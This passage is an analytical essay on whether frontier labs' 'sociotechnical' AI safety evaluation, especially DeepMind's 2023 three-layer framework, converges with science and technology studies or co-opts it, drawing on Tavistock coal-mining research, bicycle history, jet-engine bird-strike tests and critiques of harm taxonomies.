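# Sociotechnical safety evaluation at frontier AI labs: convergence with science studies or co-optation?

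## What science studies says about technology and testing

Sociotechnical safety evaluation judges how safe an AI system is by examining the people and institutions around it as well as the model itself. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly judged safety by prompting a model and scoring its responses. In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a "sociotechnical" approach that keeps these tests as a capability layer and adds two others. The human interaction layer evaluates what happens to and between people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer evaluates the system's effects on institutions, society, the economy and the natural environment.

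The word "sociotechnical" was already about seventy years old when frontier AI labs took it up. It has long been used in research on how technology and society shape each other, including in science studies, which many universities call science and technology studies. People disagree about what else the labs have adopted along with the word. The labs may be converging with science studies, with both sides changing what they do and coming to share concepts, methods and standards of evidence. Or they may be co-opting it, by taking in critics and their ideas in a way that secures legitimacy without changing who has control. Telling these apart requires knowing the original ideas, the oldest of which came from research in a coal mine.

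### Where the word came from

Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research and consulting body, coined "socio-technical" around 1950 while studying British mining. According to Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, the researchers' client owned a large mine. New machinery should have raised output per worker, but it had broken up the miners' small teams, and their discontent was offsetting the gains.

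Eric Trist, a founder of the institute, gave a different account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). He recalled that the state had just nationalised the mines, and that the researchers were not welcome at the coal face under the new National Coal Board. They gained access through Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, who revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported an unusual seam. Local managers and the union agreed to a study.

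On that seam, the Haighmoor, groups of men swapped jobs and shifts among themselves and worked with very little supervision. Absenteeism was low, accidents were rare and output was high. Elsewhere in the pit, as in most of the industry, mechanisation had brought the "longwall" method, in which many men worked along a long coal face, each doing one task, and supervisors coordinated them. Engineers assumed that the machinery dictated this arrangement, but Trist concluded that the work could be organised in other ways, and that output and job satisfaction both depended on how well the technical and social sides fitted each other. This led to the proposal to treat the people, organisation and machinery of a system as one unit of analysis, which is the strict meaning of "sociotechnical".

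The Haighmoor seam differed from the others in its geology and layout, so it was weak evidence by itself. *Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, describes a later project in Durham that compared two longwall faces with similar conditions, equipment and personnel, where the men organised the work differently. By Trist's account, output on the self-organising face was 25 percent higher, at lower cost, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half.

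The industry's managers did very little with this research. The divisional board that oversaw the Haighmoor colliery stopped the research there because it feared the shift of power that would follow if work groups gained autonomy. The National Coal Board received the Durham results in 1958 and did not dispute them, but it had other priorities.

It is roughly right that the word "sociotechnical" began in consultancy for management. The money came through a government productivity committee, the aim was to raise output without much capital spending, and managers could end a study by withdrawing permission. But the unions also consented, and the miners had invented the arrangement that impressed the researchers. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) describes the tradition as a humanistic set of principles. Its weakness was that managers could host the research, accept its findings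 and carry on as before.

### Constructivism and the bicycle

Scholars in science studies later took up the word "socio-technical" and dropped the hyphen. The Tavistock researchers had mostly looked for the best match between a technology and a workforce, but these sociologists asked how a technology came to take the form it did.

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, applied a rule from the sociology of scientific knowledge to technology. The rule, called symmetry, is to explain beliefs that scientists now accept, such as the existence of X-rays, with the same kinds of cause as beliefs they have rejected, such as the existence of N-rays, a supposed form of radiation. Under this rule, a historian cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people often disagreed about what counted as "working".

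Pinch and Bijker's example was the bicycle, which in the 1870s typically had a huge front wheel and a high saddle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups around it: producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists, and people who opposed cycling altogether. Young men saw it as a sporting machine on which to show off, while women and older men saw it as a dangerous way of getting about, and each view suggested a different next design. Pinch and Bijker called this variation in meaning interpretative flexibility, and they called a set of people who attach the same meanings to an artefact a relevant social group.

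*The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes from UMSL, says that Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration. It won them over because it was fast. The tyre thus succeeded by solving a different problem from the one Dunlop had set out to solve, and after about 1898 the standard bicycle had a diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker call this settling of a design "closure". Closure can also be rhetorical, when enough people accept an announcement that the problem has gone away. Advertisements for improved safety features are one of the standard examples.

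Constructivism is the view that social groups and institutions partly determine what a technology is and what counts as it working or being safe. Chen and Metcalf point out that social construction does not mean engineers make up knowledge as they please. The air tyre, for example, really was faster, but its speed would not have settled anything if riders had not cared about speed.

The bicycle story has critics within the field. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) doubts that it deals adequately with conflict between groups or with the wider society. *The Social Construction of Technology* (Klein and Kleinman) accepts that a design could always have turned out differently, but describes the approach as centred on the agency of groups and adds social structure to the analysis. The objection has force, because some groups own the factory and others never get to state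 their problem. Later work is broader in scope. *Up the Vélorution* (Rosen, 2002) describes technology, economics, politics and culture as developing together in "sociotechnical ensembles". Sheila Jasanoff's concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries" extends the idea to whole nations, which settle on visions of a good technological future and use policy to support them.

### What a test can show

In 1993 Trevor Pinch applied the same argument to testing. An engineer infers from a device's good performance under test conditions that it will perform well in use. This inference holds only if test and use are alike in the respects that matter, which the test result cannot establish. The crucial question, as Pinch and Harry Collins put it in a book quoted by UNC Charlotte's *The Naked Launch*, is "how similar is the test to the actual use?" Whether things look similar depends on what one wants to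 do with them, so people have to agree that test and use are similar enough, and that agreement is a social achievement.

*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) uses the example of bird-strike tests on jet engines. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new engine, the manufacturer has to show that it can withstand sucking in birds. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it up to maximum climbing speed and fire a dead four-pound chicken into it from a compressed-air cannon. They also fire volleys of eight medium birds and sixteen small ones. The engine fails if it catches fire or throws blade fragments through its casing. In the tests with smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its power.

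The regulator and its critics disagree about how closely bird-strike tests on jet engines resemble flight. The tests use chickens because they are cheap, but jets seldom hit chickens in the air. They hit ducks and gulls of similar weight, whose different shape and density can change the damage. Sixteen small birds represent a flock, yet one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The cannon fires the birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at take-off and landing. Critics want 250, the usual speed limit at low altitude. The regulator replies that a faster bird makes the test milder, which the pilots' association calls an unproven assumption. Downer found that both sides relied on assumptions that nobody had tested or could test. Whether an engine passes also depends on how representative the test is judged to be. If an engine fails after two birds hit the same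 blade, the regulator may still pass it on the ground that such a hit is unrepresentative.

The lesson of the chicken test is that nobody really knows a complex machine until they have long experience with it in service. A newly released AI model has no such experience behind it. The test is still worth something, and Downer considers the safety of air travel beyond dispute.

More testing does not remove this difficulty. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch apply what they call the experimenter's regress to technology. You need to know the right result to tell whether a test was good, but you need a good test to know the right result. In practice, expert communities break the circle by agreeing on what counts as adequate testing. Schuster (2020), in *An Introduction to the History and Social Studies of Science*, calls the outcome of any test a judgement that emerges among a relevant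 group of judges, and adds that this does not make science bad or wrong.

Another question is who belongs to the group that judges a test. In *Put to the Test*, Marres and Stark (2020) complain that older studies located the social inside the test, in experts' conventions, and paid less attention to the other people it affected. One classic study of American missile accuracy opens with the Marshall Islanders the Pentagon had moved off Kwajalein, then analyses the conventions of accredited practitioners. Marres and Stark want researchers to ask what a test sets in motion as well as what it resolves.

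Their main historical example is nuclear testing. The tests were officially meant to evaluate the weapons, but fallout got into grass, milk and bones. In 1958 a group of citizens and scientists in St. Louis, whom nobody had consulted about the tests, ran their own test of what the testing was doing to people. They asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth and collected almost 15,000 in the first year. Children born in 1954 had four times as much radioactive strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1951, and the finding helped bring about the partial test ban of 1963.

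Marres and Stark go further than Pinch, arguing that many present-day tests deliberately change the social setting in which they take place, so that society itself is under test. In 2014, about 270,000 people downloaded a personality quiz on Facebook. The quiz's maker used it to harvest tens of millions of profiles, and the firm Cambridge Analytica used the data in political campaigning. Such a test is already part of real life, so asking whether it resembles real use is not enough.

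### Sharing power and appearing to share it

The St. Louis parents forced their way in, but organisations can also invite outsiders in. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied what happens when they do. The book is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government created in 1933 to develop a poor river region and which grew into the country's largest electric utility. The book became a standard text on bureaucracy, and Hargrove's *Prisoners of Myth* (1994) built a history of the Authority's leadership on it.

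Selznick defines co-optation as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership or policy-making to head off threats to its stability. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence to a group strong enough to hurt it. The Tennessee Valley Authority handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their allies among the established farmers, and those allies then influenced its policy, for instance against public ownership of land around the reservoirs. In formal co-optation, the organisation shares the public signs of participation and the administrative work but keeps control of the decisions. Local voluntary associations, for example, helped to carry out programmes that others had designed.

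"Co-optation" now mostly refers to the formal kind. Selznick's other case still matters, because an organization that really shares power may share it with those who are already powerful. *Power Plays*, a later re-examination of the Tennessee Valley Authority's early years, gives conflict and domination an even larger role.

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) finds something close to formal co-optation in the technology industry's embrace of ethics. Companies published principles and set up oversight boards, but the boards could not veto projects. In 2020 the human rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. A practical way to tell whether companies are sharing power with outsiders or only appearing to is to look at what happens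 when the outsiders say no.

### How a critical idea becomes a mechanism

Ideas can also lose their force without anyone intending it. Philip Agre earned a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988, later became a social scientist, and in 1997 described his attempt to reform AI research from within.

Agre's central observation was that the field's key terms had both an everyday and a technical meaning, and that researchers moved between the two without noticing. "Planning" could describe any orderly behaviour, but it could also mean building a data structure, much like a computer program, and then executing it. So when a critic said that people do not get through the day by executing plans, researchers took this to mean that human behaviour has no order, which sounded absurd.

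Agre had come to that criticism by filling notebooks with detailed accounts of everyday routines, such as washing the dishes. Agre turned to philosophy and sociology only afterwards, to find words for the ideas in the notebooks, and read Martin Heidegger and Harold Garfinkel, who describe what ordinary activity is like for the people engaged in it. Colleagues' standing reply was that Agre should build a system that beat theirs. Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, built Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising from moment to moment. Other researchers cited the paper on Pengi widely. But the field, encouraged by military interest in battlefield robots, took from it a new family of planning techniques, under names such as "reactive planning", even though Agre had challenged the idea of planning itself. Agre conceded that Pengi had kept some of the old assumptions, including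 a bird's-eye view of its world.

Agre said that none of this required bad faith, and he did not give up on technical work. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) reconstructs his alternative, a "critical technical practice" in which researchers treat AI as a kind of mathematised philosophy and examine the metaphors they have inherited. Safety evaluation faces the same danger because it depends on operationalisation, the step of turning a broad concept such as "misinformation harm" into something evaluators can observe and measure. Every measurement needs this step, but it becomes a problem when people call the score by the concept's name and objections to the score no longer make sense to them.

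### Four tests

This history suggests four questions to put to a lab that calls its evaluations sociotechnical.

The concept test is whether the lab treats social factors as part of the system or only as the surroundings for a finished product. Data & Society's *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher* assumes that no system is purely technical, since each embodies choices about whose perspective counts. A lab would pass if it counted its own raters, policies and business model among the things that make the system safe or unsafe, and fail if it treated "context" only as a list of places where a finished model might do damage.

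The methodological question is whether interpretive work counts as evidence. Interviews and long observation show what a system means to the people around it, and the Tavistock researchers used them to learn why the Haighmoor men worked as they did. A lab might commission such work but use it only to suggest ideas for a benchmark, an automated set of scored questions. The lab would then be treating the benchmark as evidence but not the fieldwork.

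Practice is the easiest to check. The test is whether anyone evaluates the human interaction and systemic impact layers (together, the outer layers), or whether they exist mainly in theory.

The two parts of the authority test are whether people outside the lab can define what counts as a harm and whether a result can delay, alter or stop a release. Green sees the whole argument over technology ethics as a question of authority, about who gets to say what "ethics" entails.

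A lab may pass some of these and fail others. The National Coal Board received a study that treated men and machinery as one system, rested on years of observation underground and measured results at the coal face. The study would have done well on concept, method and practice, but the Board changed nothing. Conversely, a lab could give an outside body a veto over its releases but let that body judge them by benchmark scores alone.

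## What the 2023 DeepMind framework proposes

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) sets out the three layers for researchers, policymakers and lab executives. Its thirteen authors all worked at Google DeepMind. They begin by objecting that each developer runs its own mix of tests, which makes results hard to compare and leaves some risks untested. They also object that most tests look at the model by itself, which their survey of existing evaluations confirmed.

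The main claim of "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" is that context determines whether a capability does harm. A model's invented facts may be harmless in satire, but they can be dangerous when someone acts on them as medical or legal advice. To judge whether a model is safe, evaluators therefore need to know who uses it, for what purpose and under which circumstances. The paper draws this claim from safety engineering, and the related idea of a "sociotechnical gap" from earlier research on the ethics and fairness of AI.

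### Safety as a property of the whole system

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Marchal and colleagues, 2023), an alternative abstract on DeepMind's website, describes an approach that "evolves from a system safety perspective". System safety is the branch of engineering that treats safety as a matter of how the parts of a whole system interact and are controlled. American aerospace engineers pioneered it in the 1950s, when military aircraft and missiles had grown too complex to make safe one part at a time. The DeepMind approach relies on the modern version that Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

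Leveson begins by arguing that engineers confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident can happen even when every part is reliable. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although neither its legs nor its software had failed. Lowering the legs during descent produced spurious signals, which was normal. The software was specified to treat these signals as a landing, so it shut off the engines. The designers had not allowed for how the legs and the software would interact.

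The same thing happens when some of the parts are people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The first officer, who was supposed to check, had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light to show whether they were shut. Water flooded the car deck, which had no dividing walls so that vehicles could drive straight through, and 193 people died. Leveson points out that the people in charge of the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable had each acted "reliably" on the information they had, but none of them knew how their decisions would combine.

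Safety is therefore an emergent property, which only the system as a whole can have. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but can't judge whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Legislatures constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and managers constrain engineers and operators. Each level needs reports from the one below to know whether its constraints are working, and accidents happen when this control is inadequate.

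Weidinger and colleagues adopt the argument that assessing a system's components separately does not establish that the whole is safe. They say this applies to generative AI because software and people interact with great freedom. The framework's layers differ in what an evaluator examines, and they leave out Leveson's chain of control, in which the people and institutions at each level have power over the level below.

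### The sociotechnical gap

The DeepMind paper uses "sociotechnical gap" to mean what is missing when evaluators judge safety only by technical components, such as training data and model architecture. One of the works it cites for this is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Selbst, boyd and colleagues, who wrote about their own field, the attempt to build machine-learning systems that treat people fairly.

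Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a black box, described by its inputs and outputs. Researchers had applied this habit to fairness, defining it as a mathematical property of the box. Selbst and colleagues call this an abstraction error because fairness is a property of courts and hiring processes, and the software is only one part of those.

Many American courts, for example, use software to score the risk that a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing. The software's designers might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the scores will keep racial disparities below some limit. But the judge decides whether to release the defendant, and the guarantee may not hold if the judge follows the score only some of the time or overrides it more readily in some kinds of cases. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, because the designers guarantee the fairness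 of a system without including the judge in their analysis of it.

They describe four other traps. Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer fit, and into the formalism trap when they let a formula stand in for a contested concept. For instance, whether it is legal to fire someone can depend entirely on the reason, which a formula that looks only at outcomes will miss. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the people around it. Judges who see a number for dangerousness may start to give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no number. The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technological.

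The remedies come from science studies. Selbst and colleagues adopt the sociologist John Law's advice to draw a system's boundary around people and institutions as well as machines. They also use Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, whose engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or pay for electricity. Software that is "fair" in one place may likewise be unfair in another. They use Pinch and Bijker's concept of closure to explain how computer scientists who agree that fairness is a mathematical problem can declare it solved while the people whom the software is used to judge still consider it open.

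Weidinger and colleagues follow this paper almost word for word in describing a sociotechnical system as one in which humans and machines are both necessary for the technology to work as intended. They also repeat its warning about portability when they discuss reusing old tests on new kinds of model. But in a footnote they define "AI system" more narrowly, as a trained model, with any further training and filters, that is ready to go into a product. Their framework evaluates this system and treats users, institutions and wider society as layers of context around it.

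### The three layers

The capability layer covers a model's outputs and the components that produce them. Evaluators might measure how often the model makes factual errors and how much energy it uses, or check whether it performs worse in some languages and whether its training data contains private information. They can run benchmarks or ask human annotators to judge outputs against written criteria. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or programs try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour.

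"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" identifies faults in all of these methods. Annotators rarely represent the wider population, and merging their labels into one "correct" answer can erase a minority's view. Benchmarks need few enough resources to run throughout development, but they often support narrower conclusions than their names suggest. Red teaming depends on the skill and imagination of the testers, and users still tend to find new failures once a model is public.

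At the human interaction layer, evaluators ask whether people use a system as its designers intended, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether users trust or rely on it too much. The framework also includes harm to annotators at this layer, since their work can expose them to disturbing material. Evaluation here always needs human participants, and the 2023 framework treats simulated participants as too immature a method to support safety decisions.

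Behavioural experiments can isolate a cause, but they often use a small, unrepresentative group in an artificial setting. User research studies a particular product, sometimes in the hospital or office where people use it, so its findings may not carry over to other products. Companies already employ user researchers, mostly to improve their products, and "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" suggests that these teams study risks too. Passive monitoring of a deployed system shows how people use it over time, but it can seldom establish cause and effect.

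Some effects at the systemic impact layer appear only at scale. If many people write with the same model, their work may become more alike, which no single conversation would reveal. Evaluators can also study smaller settings, such as how an AI tool changes care at one hospital. Pilot studies and staged releases let researchers watch such changes closely, including through ethnography, in which they observe a group of people at work. Researchers can also use impact assessments to track broader indicators such as employment, and forecasts and simulations to try to anticipate harm.

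"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" lists the weaknesses of these methods too. Effects that appear in a small pilot may vanish once everyone adopts the system. Retrospective assessments come too late to guide the release of the system they assess. Forecasts rest on debatable assumptions. For example, a forecaster may establish that AI can do much of a job without knowing whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

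*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for the public, draws the layers as concentric circles, with context increasing outwards. The boundaries between layers are gradual. For example, red teaming is a capability test when evaluators look at the outputs, but a human interaction test when they look at how hard it was for the tester to get them. The outer layers also influence the inner ones, since society helps form annotators' opinions, which shape the model through the data they label. Evaluators do not have to go through the layers in order. They can start on systemic impact before a release, for example by studying the economic effects of a comparable technology.

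### How a harm becomes a measurement

Some evaluation is exploratory, such as open-ended probing of a model or watching how people try to use it. A directed evaluation has four steps. Evaluators choose a target, such as bias, and decide how to measure it, for instance by the strength of a model's associations between genders and occupations. They then take the measurement and judge whether the result is good enough.

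Most harms are hard to operationalise because they are what Weidinger and colleagues call latent constructs, which nobody can observe directly with a single test. Evaluators must infer the harm from what they measure, and the inference can be wrong. For example, one test of harmful stereotyping measured how strongly language models associated certain pairs of words, but some pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

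A benchmark's narrow focus can also spread to other evaluations. Researchers built the Winogender and Winobias benchmarks for one language-processing task, working out which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to. Developers now commonly use them to assess "bias" in large models, and their focus on gender and occupation seems to have carried over into tests of image generators.

The framework recommends developing separate measures of each harm at each layer. For dangerous information, evaluators could first test whether a model will produce harmful biological information. With human participants, they could then measure how likely people are to assemble a dangerous compound by accident, or how much difficulty a malicious user has. At the systemic impact layer, they could model how a new biohazard might spread. The framework also advises evaluators to consult experts and people with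 other perspectives when defining a harm, document what a measure omits, and compare it with other measures of the same harm.

### Misinformation, layer by layer

The paper's longest worked example is misinformation, defined as the often unintentional spread of false, inaccurate or misleading information. At the capability layer, the paper proposes measuring the factuality, credibility and societal relevance of a model's outputs.

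To measure factuality, a program can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model gives false answers it learned from human writing. Human annotators can check whether statements have a source behind them, although the usual methods don't consider whether the source is trustworthy. All of these methods require a settled truth to check against. Political questions may not have one, and the accepted answer on a subject like Covid-19 can change and make the test outdated.

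A false output may also mislead nobody. The framework's example is a video of a cat scuba diving. Evaluators therefore need to know how credible an output is. Automated scores measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, but critics have found that some match human perception poorly. Even a perfect realism score would not account for what viewers already believe or where they come across the image.

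Societal relevance is harder to measure. A fake video of a protest can do more damage just before an election than at other times, and what counts as newsworthy differs from place to place. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* offers no ready metric and suggests that fact-checkers, journalists and misinformation experts draw up criteria.

At the human interaction layer, evaluators can test whether the outputs deceive people. In a typical experiment, participants try to tell synthetic content from human-made content or to spot misinformation. Several studies had found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation did. Other experiments measure persuasion by testing whether exposure to synthetic content changes people's political views or gives them false beliefs. Experiments can also show who is vulnerable. One study found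 that people were better at identifying deepfake videos when the synthetic person matched their own demographic group.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" adds that misinformation can lead people to disbelieve things that are true, which a test for false beliefs alone would miss. Remedies can also have side effects. When some content is labelled "fake", people may think unlabelled content is more accurate than it is, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Experiments that test people's beliefs can measure such effects on individuals, but not on a whole society's trust in its news.

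At the systemic impact layer, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* suggests that researchers could track a population's trust in the media, as others had done for social media, and measure how much misleading synthetic content is in circulation. An earlier study had estimated the prevalence of fake news in the United States from nationally representative samples of what people watched and read on phones, computers and television, and the paper suggests its method would extend to synthetic content. Another study had compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system, to see whether people were contributing less human-written material to the open web.

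The framework also includes tests of watermarks and other detection tools in this layer, because the results indicate how easily synthetic content could contaminate public information. Existing tools often performed poorly on languages other than English and on compressed or resized files.

Effects at the systemic impact layer can be measured only after release, because they need time and wide adoption to develop. It is also difficult to show that a particular system caused a change, because the evidence is observational data about long and complicated processes. The framework describes this as a general weakness of impact assessments.

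The case study catalogues possible measures. Weidinger and colleagues do not run them on a model or set a level at which misinformation becomes unacceptable. They say integrating results from all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but do not explain how an evaluator should combine, for example, a good factuality score with a worrying result on persuasion.

### Who should do the evaluating

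The paper assigns each layer mainly to whoever is best placed to evaluate it. Developers have primary responsibility for evaluating capability, because they know the most about the system and have the most control over it. Companies that build applications on a model are best placed to evaluate human interaction. They may also hold private data on how customers use the product, which puts them in a key position to study some systemic impacts.

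Governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to evaluate systemic impact. They may have specialist knowledge of a field such as finance or public health. Governments are also responsible for public safety and can follow effects over many years.

Responsibility for each layer is spread across different actors, as a chart in Weidinger and Isaac's summary shows. They see good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too. Often one company both develops a model and sells products that use it, so it may be responsible for both the capability and human interaction layers. Outsiders need access to a model to test it before its release, which Weidinger and Isaac say may require new infrastructure and incentives.

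The framework also calls for some evaluators to be independent of developers because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers repeatedly run the same safety test while building a model, they end up improving its score on that test. Evaluators who give assurances about safety should therefore keep their tests secret from developers.

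### The limits the authors concede

Weidinger and colleagues devote several pages to the limits of evaluation. Some harms will always escape it, because nobody can test every use of a general-purpose system or look for a failure that nobody has imagined. Timing is also difficult, because a system's effects become clearer only as its design becomes harder to change. Weidinger and colleagues therefore propose evaluating a system repeatedly, from planning until well after release.

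"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" also states that evaluation is never value-neutral, because someone has to decide which harms matter, what good performance looks like and whose opinions to collect. Evaluators who measure "social bias" through gender and occupation have already judged where bias is likely to do damage. The people who make these choices tend to be English-speaking or Western, and annotators are disproportionately young, female, educated and white. The paper recommends that evaluators document their choices and, ideally, settle the significant ones through inclusive deliberation.

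*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* acknowledges that evaluation is sometimes inappropriate because measurement can itself do harm. Sorting people by ethnicity, sexual orientation or gender identity may make fluid or contested categories seem fixed. Treating race as a fixed attribute can also misrepresent how a system affects different groups. Collecting sensitive data may endanger a community or violate its privacy. Some communities may not want evaluators to include them because of the time it takes or because inclusion means surveillance.

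Under the framework, a threshold for what counts as "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from an adequate institution or process, such as an expert group, a democratic body or fair deliberation centred on the people whom the system may affect. The right threshold also depends on the use, since a factual error may matter more in a news application than in a creative writing tool.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" also insists that evaluation "must have real consequences". A company has to fund it, carry it out in time to influence decisions and give the results to decision-makers inside or outside the company. Accountable, well-staffed teams that are separate from the developers should do the work. If they find a risk, the organisation deploying the system needs to be able to mitigate it, delay or stop the release, or suspend a system already in use until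 it has resolved the concern. The paper places this duty on the deploying organisation and does not name an outside body that could force it to act.

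## Arguments over whether the layers keep or lose the constructivist point

Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to study the context in which people use a capability. Constructivists make the stronger claim that society helps determine what the technology is, so there is no finished object for the context to act on. A lab could run every test in the DeepMind framework and still miss this point. The critics who come closest to making this argument were mostly writing about related subjects, such as lists of AI harms or an international safety report, so we need to check whether their arguments apply to the layers.

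### A technical core with society around it

Chen and Metcalf distinguish a sociotechnical view from the truism that technology and society influence each other, which treats them as separate things that sometimes meet. On the sociotechnical view, any explanation of why a system succeeded or failed must include the social part from the start. The DeepMind layers look a lot like the truism, because evaluators test a model at the centre and each further layer adds context.

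A defender of the layers can reply that Weidinger and colleagues describe gradual boundaries between them and feedback from society into the model. They also write that AI systems are "sociotechnical and political entities" whose designers build values into them. Chen and Metcalf give this defense some support. In a footnote, they agree with science studies scholars that a system is sociotechnical even inside the laboratory, but they think policymakers can still separate questions that arise before deployment from those that arise after it. They also accept that some questions are plainly technical, such as whether the code works and whether the system meets its specification.

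This concession is not enough for the defender, because Chen and Metcalf separate questions by when they arise, whereas the DeepMind layers separate the things that evaluators examine. That separation is hardest to maintain in the central layer. The framework's list of harms, for example, defines toxic content as content that violates "community standards". Weidinger and colleagues add that human annotation serves as the ground truth for most risks, because whether an output is offensive or misleading is a matter of human judgement. A toxicity score therefore reflects a community's standards and some annotators' reading of them, as well as the model's behaviour, so the same model could score differently in a different community.

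Weidinger and colleagues discuss the problems of annotation at length. But putting the capability layer in the middle makes it easy for a lab to call its capability tests "the technical part" and treat everything else as an extra. Before running its first test, a lab that took the constructivist point seriously would ask whose standards it was applying.

Weidinger and colleagues reject the older habit in safety engineering of adding up separate assessments of components, yet their own framework lets evaluators assess each layer independently and integrate the results afterwards. If the layers interact as much as they say, adding up three separate results would repeat the mistake with layers instead of components.

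None of this makes it wrong to divide up the work. Engineers learn something real by firing a chicken into an engine on a test stand, even though the test doesn't reproduce how an airline operates. The objection does hold against anyone who treats a capability score as a fact about the model alone.

### Whether a harm exists before anyone defines it

Weidinger and colleagues call most harms latent constructs, which evaluators can only infer. A constructivist will worry that this vocabulary assumes the harm exists in full before anyone measures it. Weidinger and colleagues also write that some information "inevitably gets lost" when evaluators turn a harm into a metric, and that a test may capture only part of its target, which makes sense only if there was a whole target to begin with.

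One of their own examples shows why that is doubtful. They suggest that researchers could study how students use chatbots for school assignments, and who considers which uses to be "cheating". Schools decide what counts as cheating, and may decide differently next year, so there is no hidden quantity of cheating for teachers, students and parents to estimate.

The best reply is that Weidinger and colleagues call the choice of a valid measure "a contestable decision" and expect evaluators to keep revising their metrics. But people may contest either how well a test tracks bias or what bias is, and most of the remedies suit the first kind of dispute. For instance, if two measures of the same harm disagree, evaluators learn that they have defined the harm in different ways, but not which definition to adopt. Consulting people with other perspectives goes further because they may reject the definition,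 but the framework does not specify what should happen if they do.

Two of the framework's authors returned to the problem with outside researchers in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges that what AI evaluators want to measure is often "abstract and even contested". It argues that other fields improved their measurements by going back and forth between the concept and the instrument, citing thermometers and cars as examples.

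Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and the effort to build reliable ones taught scientists more about temperature itself. The car industry at first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, and the response was driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to seat belts and vehicle design. This produced the idea of "crashworthiness", for which the manufacturer is responsible. In Europe the idea later grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

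Weidinger, Raji and colleagues present the histories of the thermometer and of car safety as the gradual refinement of a measurement. That description fits temperature better than car safety, because things were hot or cold before anyone built a thermometer. The facts of a car crash don't determine whether to attribute it to the driver or the car, or whether a "safe" car has to protect pedestrians. Campaigners and regulators settled those questions by arguing over them, which gave engineers something new to measure.

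Some harms exist before anyone defines them, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. A person can die after following a chatbot's medical advice, however anyone defines harm. People still have to decide whether the model, the user or the health service failed, and their answer affects which tests people build. Whether something counts as cheating, offensive or biased depends more on the definition, so other people could reasonably want a say when a lab team picks a metric for one of these.

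### Who may trade one impact for another

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024), Berman, Cooper and colleagues turn this into an argument about power. One of the four authors, Ben Hutchinson, worked at Google Research, so the criticism comes partly from inside Google. They criticize taxonomies, the classified lists of harms that evaluators use to decide what to test. They cite an earlier taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and others, not the layered framework. Their argument still applies to the framework, which has its own taxonomy of six broad areas of harm, merged from earlier lists.

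Berman and colleagues observe that researchers keep writing taxonomies for particular technologies, such as speech generators, text-to-image models and AI agents. This makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and its developer look like the main person to deal with it. Taxonomies for different social settings would direct attention elsewhere. Listing "community erasure" beside "intellectual property and ownership" also makes them seem like separate items that somebody, usually the developer, could weigh against each other.

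Berman and colleagues object that impacts depend on the application and the setting, that some impacts have no common scale, and that deciding which to examine is an exercise of power. Their main case concerns Indigenous languages. Developers are extending large models to many more languages, assuming that everyone should have language technology in their first language. Evaluators then look for languages in which a model performs badly, and one way to improve its performance is to collect more data. But some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities care less about wider access to language technology than about managing their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that they can pass it from one generation to the next.

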